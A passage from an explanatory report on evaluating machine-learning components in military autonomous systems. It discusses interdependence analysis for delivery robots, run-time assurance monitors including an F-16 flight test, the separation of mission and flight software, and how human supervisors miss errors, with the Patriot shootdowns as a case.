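6. Change the success threshold, which is the minimum estimated chance of success when choosing a recipient and a way to deliver.
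7. Switch recognition or navigation from ML to a traditional method.

The screen also shows the robot's current state and planned next moves, and a map that the operator can switch to a display of statistics.

### Four rows worked through

Nagy and Miller's table has 15 numbered capacities, three of which they discuss at length. The table below gives their entries for those three and for recognizing the recipient. The last column refers to the numbered functions above.

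| Row | Capacity | Performing component | Supporter | Screen functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up routes and obstacles in a database | Data loader | Operator | 1, 7 |
| 4 | Use naive Bayes to choose the best input attributes | Naive Bayes classifier and database software | Evaluator | 2, 3, 6 |
| 5 | Use a random forest to estimate probabilities and missing attributes | Random forest and database software | Evaluator | 2, 3, 6 |
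| 13 | Use computer vision to identify the recipient | Image database and vision module | Operator and recipient | 1, 4 |

The colours suggested here for these rows are only illustrative, since the example comes with no measurements.

Row 1 covers the route database lookup. The data loader retrieves stored routes and obstacles, so it is rated green as long as the records are correct. The operator can see the route on the map, anticipate the next move from the display of planned states, and take manual control or change the navigation method. An operator who knows that a street has closed could make the result more reliable, so the operator is rated yellow. Nagy and Miller conclude that this is a standard database lookup with no ML, so the Navy's normal software procedures apply.

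That conclusion holds for the lookup but perhaps not for the records. If another program used ML to find the obstacles in aerial photographs, the database could contain the ML model's errors. The evaluator should ask where the records came from before moving on.

Row 4 covers the naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from several attributes, such as weather and traffic, as if each were independent. This makes it fast and fairly easy to inspect, but it can become overconfident when the evidence overlaps. Suppose the planner is choosing between two equally likely models of the mission, and rain and poor visibility each favour the first by 4 to 1. The classifier multiplies these odds to get 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If visibility is poor only because it is raining, the poor visibility adds no evidence, and the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

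The classifier is yellow. For observability, Nagy and Miller rely on the statistical display, which the evaluator uses to check that the attributes make sense. They then go through the three questions:

- If the recommendation is poor, someone can have the algorithm run again or enter data directly.
- People might introduce errors when they do this, but Nagy and Miller expect training to deal with the problem.
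- If an enemy or an insider has tampered with the data, someone looking at the output could notice.

They conclude that the classifier's criticality could be relatively low. The case for this is stronger than for a function on the robot, because planning happens before the robots set out and the operator has to agree to the routes. There should be time to look at the numbers.

But the answers show only that a person could intervene. Someone who sees "94%" on the display has no obvious reason to suspect it should be 80%. To help people catch such an error, the display might show how much each attribute contributed and warn when two of them usually occur together. The evaluator could then plant overlapping clues and see whether people notice the overlap.

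The screen functions also need checking. Nagy and Miller's discussion relies on functions 1 and 7 for entering data, but their table lists neither for this row. Function 1 steers the robot and function 7 changes its recognition or navigation method, so it isn't clear how either would correct a planning classifier.

**Row 5: random forest.** Each decision tree in the planner's random forest learns from a slightly different sample of the data, and the forest combines their answers to estimate missing data. If nobody has counted the people near the delivery point, the forest might estimate that there are 40. The forest is also rated yellow, because some of its estimates will be wrong.

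Nagy and Miller call the forest a black box to evaluators, but they write that techniques exist to prove its results useful and that evaluators need to understand the proof. Evaluators can check the forest by hiding some known values and comparing its estimates with them. This works only if the hidden values resemble those that will be missing in use. For example, crowd counts may be missing mainly where dense crowds block the cameras, so a forest tested on quiet streets could look accurate and still underestimate the dense crowds, which matter most.

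Nagy and Miller's best design advice in the paper concerns this row. They want developers to choose the algorithm and design the screen together, so that the screen uses whatever explanations the algorithm can provide. The screen should show which data are missing, what the forest has substituted for them and how it reached the estimate. For example, "crowd: 40, estimated, with individual trees ranging from 10 to 90" would give the operator a reason to send someone to look, which the recommended route alone would not.

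The supporter's colour depends on what else that person knows. An operator with a recent photograph of the street could improve the estimate, so the rating is yellow. An operator with only the forest's own explanation may spot an absurd number but will have trouble telling 40 people from 80, so the rating is close to red.

**Row 13: computer vision.** The vision module is rated yellow. Nagy and Miller rely on an operator to check the robot's view of the person, using manual control (function 1) and visual verification (function 4). They note that such checks may not be feasible in other systems, where someone may have to accept the risk. One example would be a fast missile with no radio link.

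The three requirements help specify the operator's role. The operator needs a clear live image next to a reference photograph (observability), enough warning before the handover to compare them (predictability), and a control that reliably prevents the handover (directability). If the robot may release the package without the operator's answer, the operator is at most yellow. If the package stays locked until the operator approves, the operator is arguably orange, because delivery requires that support.

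Nagy and Miller also list the recipient as a supporter but don't explain what the recipient does. The recipient could give a password, which would be a useful check that doesn't depend on the camera. Asking "Are you the recipient?" would be much less useful because a thief could say yes.

The table leaves out several screen functions that seem relevant to this row. The operator could cancel the delivery (3), raise the threshold for choosing a recipient (6) or switch to a traditional recognition method (7). Function 7 could provide a separate path if the traditional method reads a radio tag, but not if it analyses the same camera image by different rules. An evaluator should ask which input the traditional method uses.

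In the proposed root-cause column, the evaluator might enter missing examples of lookalikes, images corrupted by rain, an operator who trusts the match too readily, and a thief in disguise. The evaluator needs to examine the training data for the missing lookalikes, run tests with the camera for the rain, and run tests with operators for the misplaced trust. For the disguise, the evaluator could ask someone to try to fool the whole system.

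### Where the table can mislead

Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective, but argue that choosing them forces the analyst to think carefully about how people and the algorithm interact. This is probably true, although two careful analysts could still disagree. The yellow category is also broad enough to cover both a recognition network that is wrong once in a thousand attempts and one that is wrong four times in ten.

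Evaluators could reduce this problem by writing the measured error rate and the test conditions next to each colour. Without measurements, two evaluators could colour the rows separately and discuss any differences. Evaluators would also have to recheck the colours as the design changes. In the DARPA contest, the operator could see the hose only after the team had built a video display, so the colour in that row depended on when the team filled it in.

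More seriously, the table treats rows separately even when one component uses another's output. The planner's search and optimisation programs rely on the random forest's estimates, but Nagy and Miller mark both programs as needing "no special attention" because neither uses ML. An ordinary software review would not reveal errors in those estimates.

Optimisation can make such errors worse. Suppose there are 20 possible routes, each with a true 85% chance of success, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 94%. The optimiser will choose that route because its estimate is too high, and the plan will usually pass a 90% success threshold that it should fail. Evaluators would find this problem only by examining the forest and the optimiser together.

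An extra column for the source of each row's inputs would let the evaluator mark the optimiser as a conventional program that depends on learned estimates and test the two together. System-theoretic process analysis should also reveal the connection, since it traces information between parts of a system.

The component column can also omit learned functions. Nagy and Miller's row for synchronised delivery lists only GPS and satellite communication equipment, although Nagy and Sivapragasam assign this function to a reinforcement-learning network. The two papers may describe different versions of the design, but an evaluator who relied on this row would apply ordinary procedures to a function that may involve ML. It is safer to start from the developer's full list of learned components and check that each one appears in the table.

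The example is also an easy test for the method. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that its control screen already reflected knowledge of interdependence analysis, so almost every row lists the screen as the source of observability, predictability and directability. This shows that the table can describe good support, but not that it helps evaluators find missing support. Nagy and Miller expect that many real systems will have no such connections and that the table will reveal this quickly. They suggest that NOSSA consider requiring an interdependence analysis with each application for certification. Trying the method first on a system with a poor screen would be a good way to find out whether this requirement is worthwhile.

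Nagy and Miller ask whether the method solves the evaluation problem and answer "Not completely." They claim only that it adds detail about which functions to evaluate, who might support them and what questions to ask. The four rows support this claim. For example, analyzing the recognition row leads to specific questions about warning time, the recipient's role and the traditional recognition method. Evaluators can't use that analysis to estimate how often the network will be wrong or how often the operator will notice.

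### Later uses

A year later, Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022) produced a much larger military application in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*. They studied a future Marine Corps aircraft whose crew would launch a drone to find targets, with help from a ground control station. They were five Army officers completing a master's degree at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Miller was one of their advisers. Their table covers 17 tasks, 33 subtasks and 85 capacities. Unlike Nagy and Miller, they compared two arrangements, one with the drone as performer and the other with the aircraft's crew.

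The analysis produced requirements for the drone. If the drone alerted the crew to every possible sign of a target, it could overload them and lose their trust. Drake and colleagues concluded that it needs information about what the crew is doing, so that it can report a danger at once but hold back a minor sighting while they are busy. The drone might also be unable to send continuous video over a weak or jammed link, so they suggested processing images on board and sending a small picture of the target instead.

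The study was less thorough about ML errors. Drake and colleagues assumed that the drone could identify targets and that it had a high level of autonomy, which might not yet be available. Several of their requirements used the words "immediately" or "instantaneously", which a tester would have to replace with a number of seconds. Their mission-planning system was only an idea, and they noted that its relationship with its users would need a separate interdependence analysis.

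They also designed an experiment with 40 participants in two-person crews, but left it for future researchers to run. Half of the crews would control the drone directly, and the other half would work with a drone that could recommend changes to its route. The experiment would test whether this kind of teamwork helps pilots, but it wouldn't show whether the table helps evaluators.

Robotics researchers have changed the table. Calvert, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles*, analysed how an operator teaches a humanoid robot to approach a task and open a door. They used one colour scale for everything, from green for what generally works to red for what is missing or never works, and drew arrows to show where each step depends on information from another. Such arrows would have made it easier to see that Nagy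 and Miller's optimiser depends on the random forest.

The charts showed that the operator had no preview of the robot standing at its destination and no tool to calculate whether it could reach the task from there, so the robot might walk into a table or stop too far away. In the door task, the video wasn't good enough to judge the position of the handle, so the operator had to go and look. This is the best evidence so far that the method can reveal missing support, although the researchers were analysing their own system and may already have known about some of the problems.

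The operator took 33 minutes to teach the robot to go through a push door, and the robot then did it automatically in 35 seconds. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a newer robot, using a system that follows coactive design principles, approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. These runs are short, and a robot that failed about a quarter of the time would still have roughly a 5% chance of 11 straight successes. The runs also tested the whole robot system, so they don't show how much coactive design contributed.

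Other researchers have extended the method to cover what the colours leave out. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* adds factors that affect whether a team member is trustworthy in a given situation, including competence, willingness and outside circumstances. This could be useful when assessing the robots' operator, who might be able to recognise a stranger but too busy to look. *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* combines the table with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps how the functions of a whole system affect one another. That could help with problems that involve several rows of the table.

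No published study appears to compare evaluators who use interdependence analysis with those who don't. Much of the work on the method comes from people with links to its developers or to Miller. Matthew Johnson, the lead author of the 2014 paper, was on Calvert's dissertation committee, and Drake and colleagues thank Johnson for advice.

Researchers could run a simple comparison by giving two groups of evaluators the same system documents, with a dozen known problems planted in them, and letting only one group use the table. They could then count the problems each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. The planted problems should include a bad estimate passed to a conventional program and a supporter who has no time to act, because an evaluator could fill in every cell of the table and still miss both.

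## Choosing who or what supports and checks each function

In most rows of their table, Nagy and Miller name either the user, a truck driver or the recipient as the supporter. For the two learned planning functions (the naive Bayes classifier and the random forest), they name the evaluator. They say little about why. In one place they write of "the evaluator or user" rerunning an algorithm, as if the two were interchangeable, but only the user takes part in missions.

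### What an evaluator can and can't do

Support could mean checking the planner's outputs before the Navy releases it to units, reviewing its statistics between missions, or intervening during a mission.

Evaluators are well placed to check outputs before release. They can run the planner on a hundred practice missions, see which attributes the classifier relied on, and reproduce a strange result until they understand it. If the results are bad, NOSSA can withhold certification.

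An evaluator is also well placed to review statistics between missions, because an evaluator can combine records from many units. Suppose the planner predicts a 90% chance of success for each of 50 missions, and only 35 succeed. If the predictions were accurate, about 45 would have succeeded, so they are almost certainly too high. An operator who ran five of those missions might have seen one or two failures and attributed them to the weather rather than suspecting the predictions.

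Intervening is different because, when a unit plans a delivery, someone has to notice a bad route and reject it before the robots leave. The evaluator is normally somewhere else, doesn't know that a street closed this morning, and has no authority over the mission. If an evaluator caught a bad route during a trial, the planner would look safer than it is, because units in the field won't have that help. The evaluator would also be judging a safeguard that they were part of. An evaluator therefore can't count as the person whose involvement lowers a function's safety rating.

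During missions, then, the operator has to be the supporter in these rows. Few operators will follow a statistical proof that the random forest works, so the screen must show them something they can check for themselves, such as the forest's crowd estimate next to a recent photograph of the street.

### Four questions about each function

An evaluator can narrow down the choice of safeguard by asking four questions:

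1. How soon after an error would harm follow?
2. Could a person see the error, using information that doesn't come from the function itself?
3. Could that person still do something about it?
4. Would communications hold for long enough?

If harm follows slowly and the answers to the other questions are yes, a person can be the main safeguard. If harm follows too fast for a person to step in, the check has to be automatic. If the operator can't see the error, they need another source of information, or the system should stay out of the conditions that cause the error. A lock or a pause can help an operator who would otherwise act too late. If the radio link may fail, the robot needs a safe default that works without the link.

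The answers for the robots might look like this:

| | Planner | Navigation | Recipient recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | Minutes or hours | About a second for a collision, minutes for a wrong street | Seconds |
| Visible to a person? | Sometimes | Yes, but a collision may be too sudden | Usually, but perhaps not with a lookalike |
| Can the person still act? | Yes, by rejecting the plan | Only for slow errors | Only if the package stays locked |
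| Communications | No link to the robots needed before departure | May fail among tall buildings | May fail among tall buildings |
| Main safeguard | Operator approval, with better information about the estimates | Automatic monitor on the robot | Lock that needs the operator's approval and a radio tag |

Navigation needs two rows in the interdependence table, one for avoiding collisions and one for following the route. If a robot is walking at 1.5 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead, the robot will reach the pedestrian in about 1.3 seconds. If the video takes half a second to reach the operator and the stop command takes another half-second to return, about a third of a second is left for the operator to notice and react and for the robot to slow down. The same operator could easily correct a robot that had turned into the wrong street.

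For the recogniser, the lock gives the operator time and keeps the package from strangers if the link fails. But a failed link still leaves the robot standing in a street with a hazardous package. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for the current mode and environment. An armed weapon, for example, is not in a safe state while a unit is transporting it, but it may be when the unit is engaging a target. Stopping may be safe for the robot in an empty street but not in a crowd. The guide recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, and a robot that loses its link could retreat to one of these.

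### What each safeguard costs

Approval before action takes time and attention, and the mission stalls if the link fails. Approval also conflicts with the requirement that both robots deliver at the same time. If the operator needs six seconds to compare each camera image with a photograph, one robot has to wait while the operator checks the other's image, and the recipient may leave after taking the first package. The unit could use two operators, or the robots could send their images earlier.

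Supervision with the power to stop, as in the veto design, takes less time, but an error gets through if the operator is distracted or the link is broken. This arrangement suits slow, visible errors such as a wrong turn, but is a poor choice for the handover.

An operator can also switch from the learned function to a conventional method. This avoids the learned function's errors but usually means worse performance, such as slower walking or fewer successful recognitions. The programme has to build, test and maintain both methods, and operators have to practise with the one they seldom use. They also need a way to tell when the learned method has become unreliable.

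An independent software monitor can react in milliseconds and doesn't get tired, but it can enforce only limits that someone can define and the robot can measure, such as its speed, its distance from an obstacle or whether it has left a permitted area. The earlier rule that the package stays locked until the robot has stopped would qualify, but no similarly simple limit separates the recipient from a lookalike. A second neural network might help, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant computing is still vulnerable to design faults and faults the copies share. Two networks trained on the same photographs could easily accept the same stranger. A different kind of evidence, such as the radio tag, would be a better check.

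The simplest option to build is a restriction on operating conditions. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. They limited the test to daylight, clear weather and a fixed band of altitudes, kept other traffic away, and put a safety pilot on board. These limits are sensible for a test, but aircraft that could be used only in these conditions would lose much of their value to a military. A person or device also has to notice if conditions move outside the limits during a mission.

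The Department of Defense's safety guide uses a single term, "deterministic checkpoint", for approval, supervision and software monitoring. At such a checkpoint, an operator or software can review what the system plans to do and approve it or step in. The guide recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, but it also accepts consent from authorised software that applies criteria an operator has set or verified. It recommends that operators be able to take control or abort the mission where this is "appropriate and feasible", which allows for a weapon with no radio link. An evaluator should therefore ask who or what gives consent at each checkpoint.

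### The seven controls on the operator's screen

Nagy and Miller match the seven controls on their screen to capacities in the table, but not to hazards. Working out which hazard each control addresses makes it easier to see what the screen doesn't cover.

| Control | Hazard it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take manual control | The robot is heading towards traffic, an obstacle or a thief | Too slow for sudden dangers, and an operator who is steering one robot can't watch the other properly |
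| 2. See the robot's actions and change who receives the package | The robot is looking for the wrong person because its instructions are wrong or out of date | A mistaken entry creates the same hazard |
| 3. Cancel the delivery | The recipient has left, or a handover has become dangerous | No use once someone has taken the package |
| 4. Check the recipient visually | The network has mistaken a stranger for the recipient | A lookalike or a dirty lens may fool the operator too |
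| 5. Abort the operation | The whole mission has become unsafe, perhaps because thieves have found the robots | The robots need somewhere safe to go |
| 6. Change the success threshold | The planner accepts a plan that is too likely to fail | Doesn't correct inflated estimates, and lowering the threshold lets worse plans through |
| 7. Switch recognition or navigation to a traditional method | The learned method is unreliable in the current conditions | The operator has to recognise the problem first |

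Cancelling and aborting both stop a delivery, but the operator may want the robot to do different things next. An operator who cancels because the recipient has left may want the robot to wait for new instructions, while one who aborts because of thieves wants it to get away. The Department of Defense's guide recommends that an abort function bring the system to a safe state, so the evaluator should ask what that state is for a robot carrying a package.

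In the table row for the handover, when the robot's arms deliver the package, Nagy and Miller list manual control, the visual check and the change of method, but not cancelling or aborting. This may just be an omission, but it is still worth testing whether the operator can cancel after the arms begin to move. The screen has buttons for approving the robots and the route, but none of the seven controls is for approving a handover, which is the most important safeguard for the recogniser.

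None of the seven controls would prevent a sudden collision, and all of them depend on the radio link once the robots are walking. Adding more buttons would not necessarily fix either problem.

### Run-time assurance step by step

Engineers call the automatic version of this protection run-time assurance. A monitor watches a complicated controller while the system is in use and hands control to a simpler one when necessary. F-16 fighters already have such a system for human pilots. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

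Run-time assurance appeals to people who work with neural networks because testing alone can't show that a network is safe enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Run-time assurance avoids some of this work by limiting what the network can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this limit is the purpose, rather than making the learned controller itself fully verifiable.

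Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the parts while discussing a draft of an industry standard for aircraft, which came out in its final form as ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021). On the delivery robot, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as walking forward at 1.5 metres per second.
2. The monitor checks the robot's situation, and possibly the proposed command, against a limit. It uses data that another conventional component has checked for errors.
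3. If the robot is within the limit, a switch passes the learned controller's command to the motors. If not, the switch selects the backup.
4. The backup does something simple, such as bringing the robot to a stop.
5. The learned controller may take over again once the robot is safely inside the limit. The designers need to leave a gap between the points for taking and returning control, or the robot may jerk back and forth between the two controllers.

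This is the switching form. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a latched form, in which the backup keeps control until the system meets set criteria, and a filtering form, which makes small changes to the learned controller's commands. Filtering interrupts the mission less. Latching could be useful after a fault that may soon return, such as a loose camera.

The switching rule is usually the difficult part. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design it for each use ("Simplex" is an older name for this arrangement). The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. If the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared from a speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 metres to stop. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 0.45 metres, and a possible sensor error adds another 0.3 metres. The monitor should therefore trigger when an obstacle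 is 1.5 metres away. If wet pavement halves the braking force, the distance rises to 2.25 metres, and a monitor set for dry ground would act too late.

Setting the trigger too far out can also make the robot useless, since it may stop for every passer-by and never reach the recipient. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a monitor can constrain a learned component so much that it becomes less effective. Its proposed design keeps ML out of the rules that detect danger, because those rules need more assurance than the component they guard.

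According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance that the function they protect would have needed without them. The programme still has to do demanding safety work, but mostly on conventional software that analysts can read. The designers also have to show that every condition in which the learned function will operate has a working monitor and a suitable backup. If the robot's distance sensor fails in fog, they must provide another sensor that works in fog or forbid operation in fog.

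One of the standard's examples is a machine-learning autopilot with a conventional recovery function and a human pilot as a second backup. Another is a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a boundary, so that it doesn't fly over a populated area. Ending the flight is a reasonable backup over empty fields, but over a town it could cause an accident that harms people on the ground.

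### A flight test on a modified F-16

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a system of this kind in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights in VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for autonomy research. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force (the load that a manoeuvre puts on the pilot and aircraft).

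Their system, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to backup. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. From this prediction it calculates a safety margin, h, which reaches zero at the edge of the region from which the aircraft can still recover. It then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

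The backup's share of control, λ, is e^(−βh) when the margin h is zero or more, where β is a positive number that the engineers choose. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. When βh is about 0.7, control is split evenly. When βh is 3, the backup's share is about 5%, and the pilot hardly notices it.

In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In another, the pilot rolled aggressively towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds, and the aircraft continued to fly alongside the boundary. In a later test, the pilot repeatedly tried for ten minutes to break the combined limits of the boundary, an altitude floor and g-force.

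Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but Guardrails enforced the g-force limits only by capping the command, and the aircraft overshot them by fractions of a g. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits because the engineers chose to leave the pilot some control there. Near the floor, the system intervened earlier than necessary. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the flights were a useful check on whether that model was good enough. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology, which is another reason for someone else to test the system.

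Most importantly for ML evaluators, Guardrails was supervising a human pilot. A pilot's attempts to break the limits are a demanding test, but a neural network might send rapid or erratic commands that no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew the same type of aircraft and a related monitor had to avoid another aircraft. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a monitor could keep a learned flight controller within limits, but the real flights didn't show this.

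### Separating mission software from flight software

In July 2026, the US Air Force published two reference architectures, which are government-owned rules for how the parts of its systems connect. The Agile Mission Suite covers mission equipment, and the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) covers software for uncrewed aircraft. Both separate the software that carries out the mission from the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely.

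The division also determines who builds each function. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer provides "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions, and a different company can provide "mission autonomy" for tactics and other mission-level functions.

The main reason for separating the two kinds of software is speed. If they were mixed, a change in tactics could require engineers to show again that the aircraft was safe to fly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* states that separation allows "rapid updates to mission software without impacting airworthiness". The Air Force also wants to avoid depending on one supplier. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed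 combat aircraft, switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own during a single flight.

Isolating the flight software from the mission software is a sensible way to protect the aircraft. If the isolation works, a crash in the mission software shouldn't disable the flight controls, and the flight software can reject a command that would overstress the wings. However, it can reject only commands that break a flight limit.

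Suppose the launcher-hunting aircraft from earlier carries a weapon, and its mission software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. The aircraft could stay at a safe altitude, avoid other traffic and remain inside its permitted area, yet still fire at the bus and kill the people on it. The Department of Defense's guide treats firing on an unintended target as a mishap and lists "erroneous target discrimination" among the possible causes. Mission software that selects targets is therefore safety-significant, even if an update to it has no effect on airworthiness.

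Run-time assurance is hard to extend to this error because the monitor would need its own reliable way to tell a bus from a launcher. A conventional monitor that relies on the same mistaken label would approve the strike. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, write that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely, but that under the traditional approach to dependability, nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning.

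Designers can still reduce the danger by requiring approval from an operator who has independent information, such as radar data, or by blocking weapon release near known hospitals and roads. The Department of Defense's guide also recommends that autonomous systems engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance. How much this helps depends on the definition. If the person authorises attacks on "missile launchers in this valley", the system could still attack the bus if the software mislabels it as a launcher. Specifying a precise location would protect a bus elsewhere in the valley, but would be little help in finding launchers that move.

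## Testing whether people can supervise the function

When a design relies on an operator to reject wrong matches, the system's safety depends partly on the operator. Evaluators shouldn't assume that operators will catch errors just because a procedure gives them that task. They need to measure how often operators catch errors in the conditions where the system will be used.

Military rules can require human control without clearly defining it. Patriot and other US Army air defence systems have to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on such systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials and developers consider the requirement met even when it amounts to little more than a "warm body" at the control station.

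### Ways a human check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, as when an operator approves a stranger because the robot wrongly reported a match. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks a thief the robot did not flag.

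Underuse, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, means rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

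Workload is how much attention and effort a job demands. An operator watching two robots may have no time to compare faces. Too little activity is also a problem, because attention drifts when nothing happens for hours. An Army general described air defence duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. An operator with calibrated trust might approve most matches quickly in good light but study each one closely in the rain. An operator who trusts the robot equally in both conditions could have the right amount of trust on average and still approve too many strangers in the rain.

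### How many errors get past the operator

Suppose the recipient recogniser is wrong in 10% of deliveries and the operator catches 80% of its errors. In 1,000 deliveries, there are 100 wrong matches, of which the operator catches 80 and misses 20:

errors that get through = component's error rate × share the operator misses = 10% × 20% = 2%

To reduce this to 0.1%, the operator could miss only one wrong match in a hundred, so they would have to catch 99%.

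Improving the component also helps, but perhaps less than the formula suggests. If its error rate fell to 1% and the operator still caught 80% of errors, 0.2% would get through. But operators who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the operator caught only half the errors, 0.5% would get through, so a tenfold improvement in the component would make the deliveries only four times safer.

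Poor visibility can cause the same problem as the lookalikes who fooled both the network and the operator. In this example, a fifth of deliveries take place in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog | All deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Component's error rate | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of errors the operator catches | 90% | 40% | 80% if testers plant errors evenly |
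| Wrong deliveries, as a share of all deliveries | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4% |

The averages are the same as before, but twice as many errors get through, because most of the component's errors happen when the operator is least able to catch them. In fog, 18% of deliveries go to the wrong person.

Wrongly rejecting correct matches also harms the mission. In the original 1,000 deliveries, the component is right 900 times. If the operator rejects 10% of these correct matches, 90 good deliveries fail, and more than half of the operator's 170 rejections are mistakes. The operator might reach the 99% target by being stricter, but if that meant rejecting 40% of correct matches, 360 good deliveries would fail. Commanders would then probably pressure the operator to approve more readily.

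### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In two of their 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing both crews. Patriot used written rules, not machine learning, but its operators, like the robots' operator, had to notice a plausible mistake in time to prevent harm.

Patriot fires only with an operator's authorisation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked in much more crowded skies. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, as SpaceNews reported. If every flight had passed a Patriot battery, mistaking one in 4,600 for a missile would have produced as many false missiles as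 real ones. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review.

The system shot down the F-18 after commanders had added a human check. Following the Tornado shootdown, they kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check the target before the system fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire. One launcher fired, and the missile's seeker then found the F-18.

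An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the Patriot and Vincennes cases to argue that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Both arguments are reasons to test the crew, screen and procedures together. A crew rehearsing the new standby procedure with a false track might well have discovered what "ready" would do.

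Testing helps only if someone acts on the results. According to Hawley, some of the same kinds of incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war. The Army later changed its training and increased oversight of decisions to fire, but in 2017 he reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### When people follow wrong advice

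In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

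People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and these participants had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice questions right, barely better than guessing.

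Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier questions, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), although some people may have done so because they were confident in their own answer.

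The cadets' result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the comparison group. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The surveys were also three years apart, and neither tested errors of omission.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result also shows how readily operators may rely on an evaluator's assurance that a component has passed its tests.

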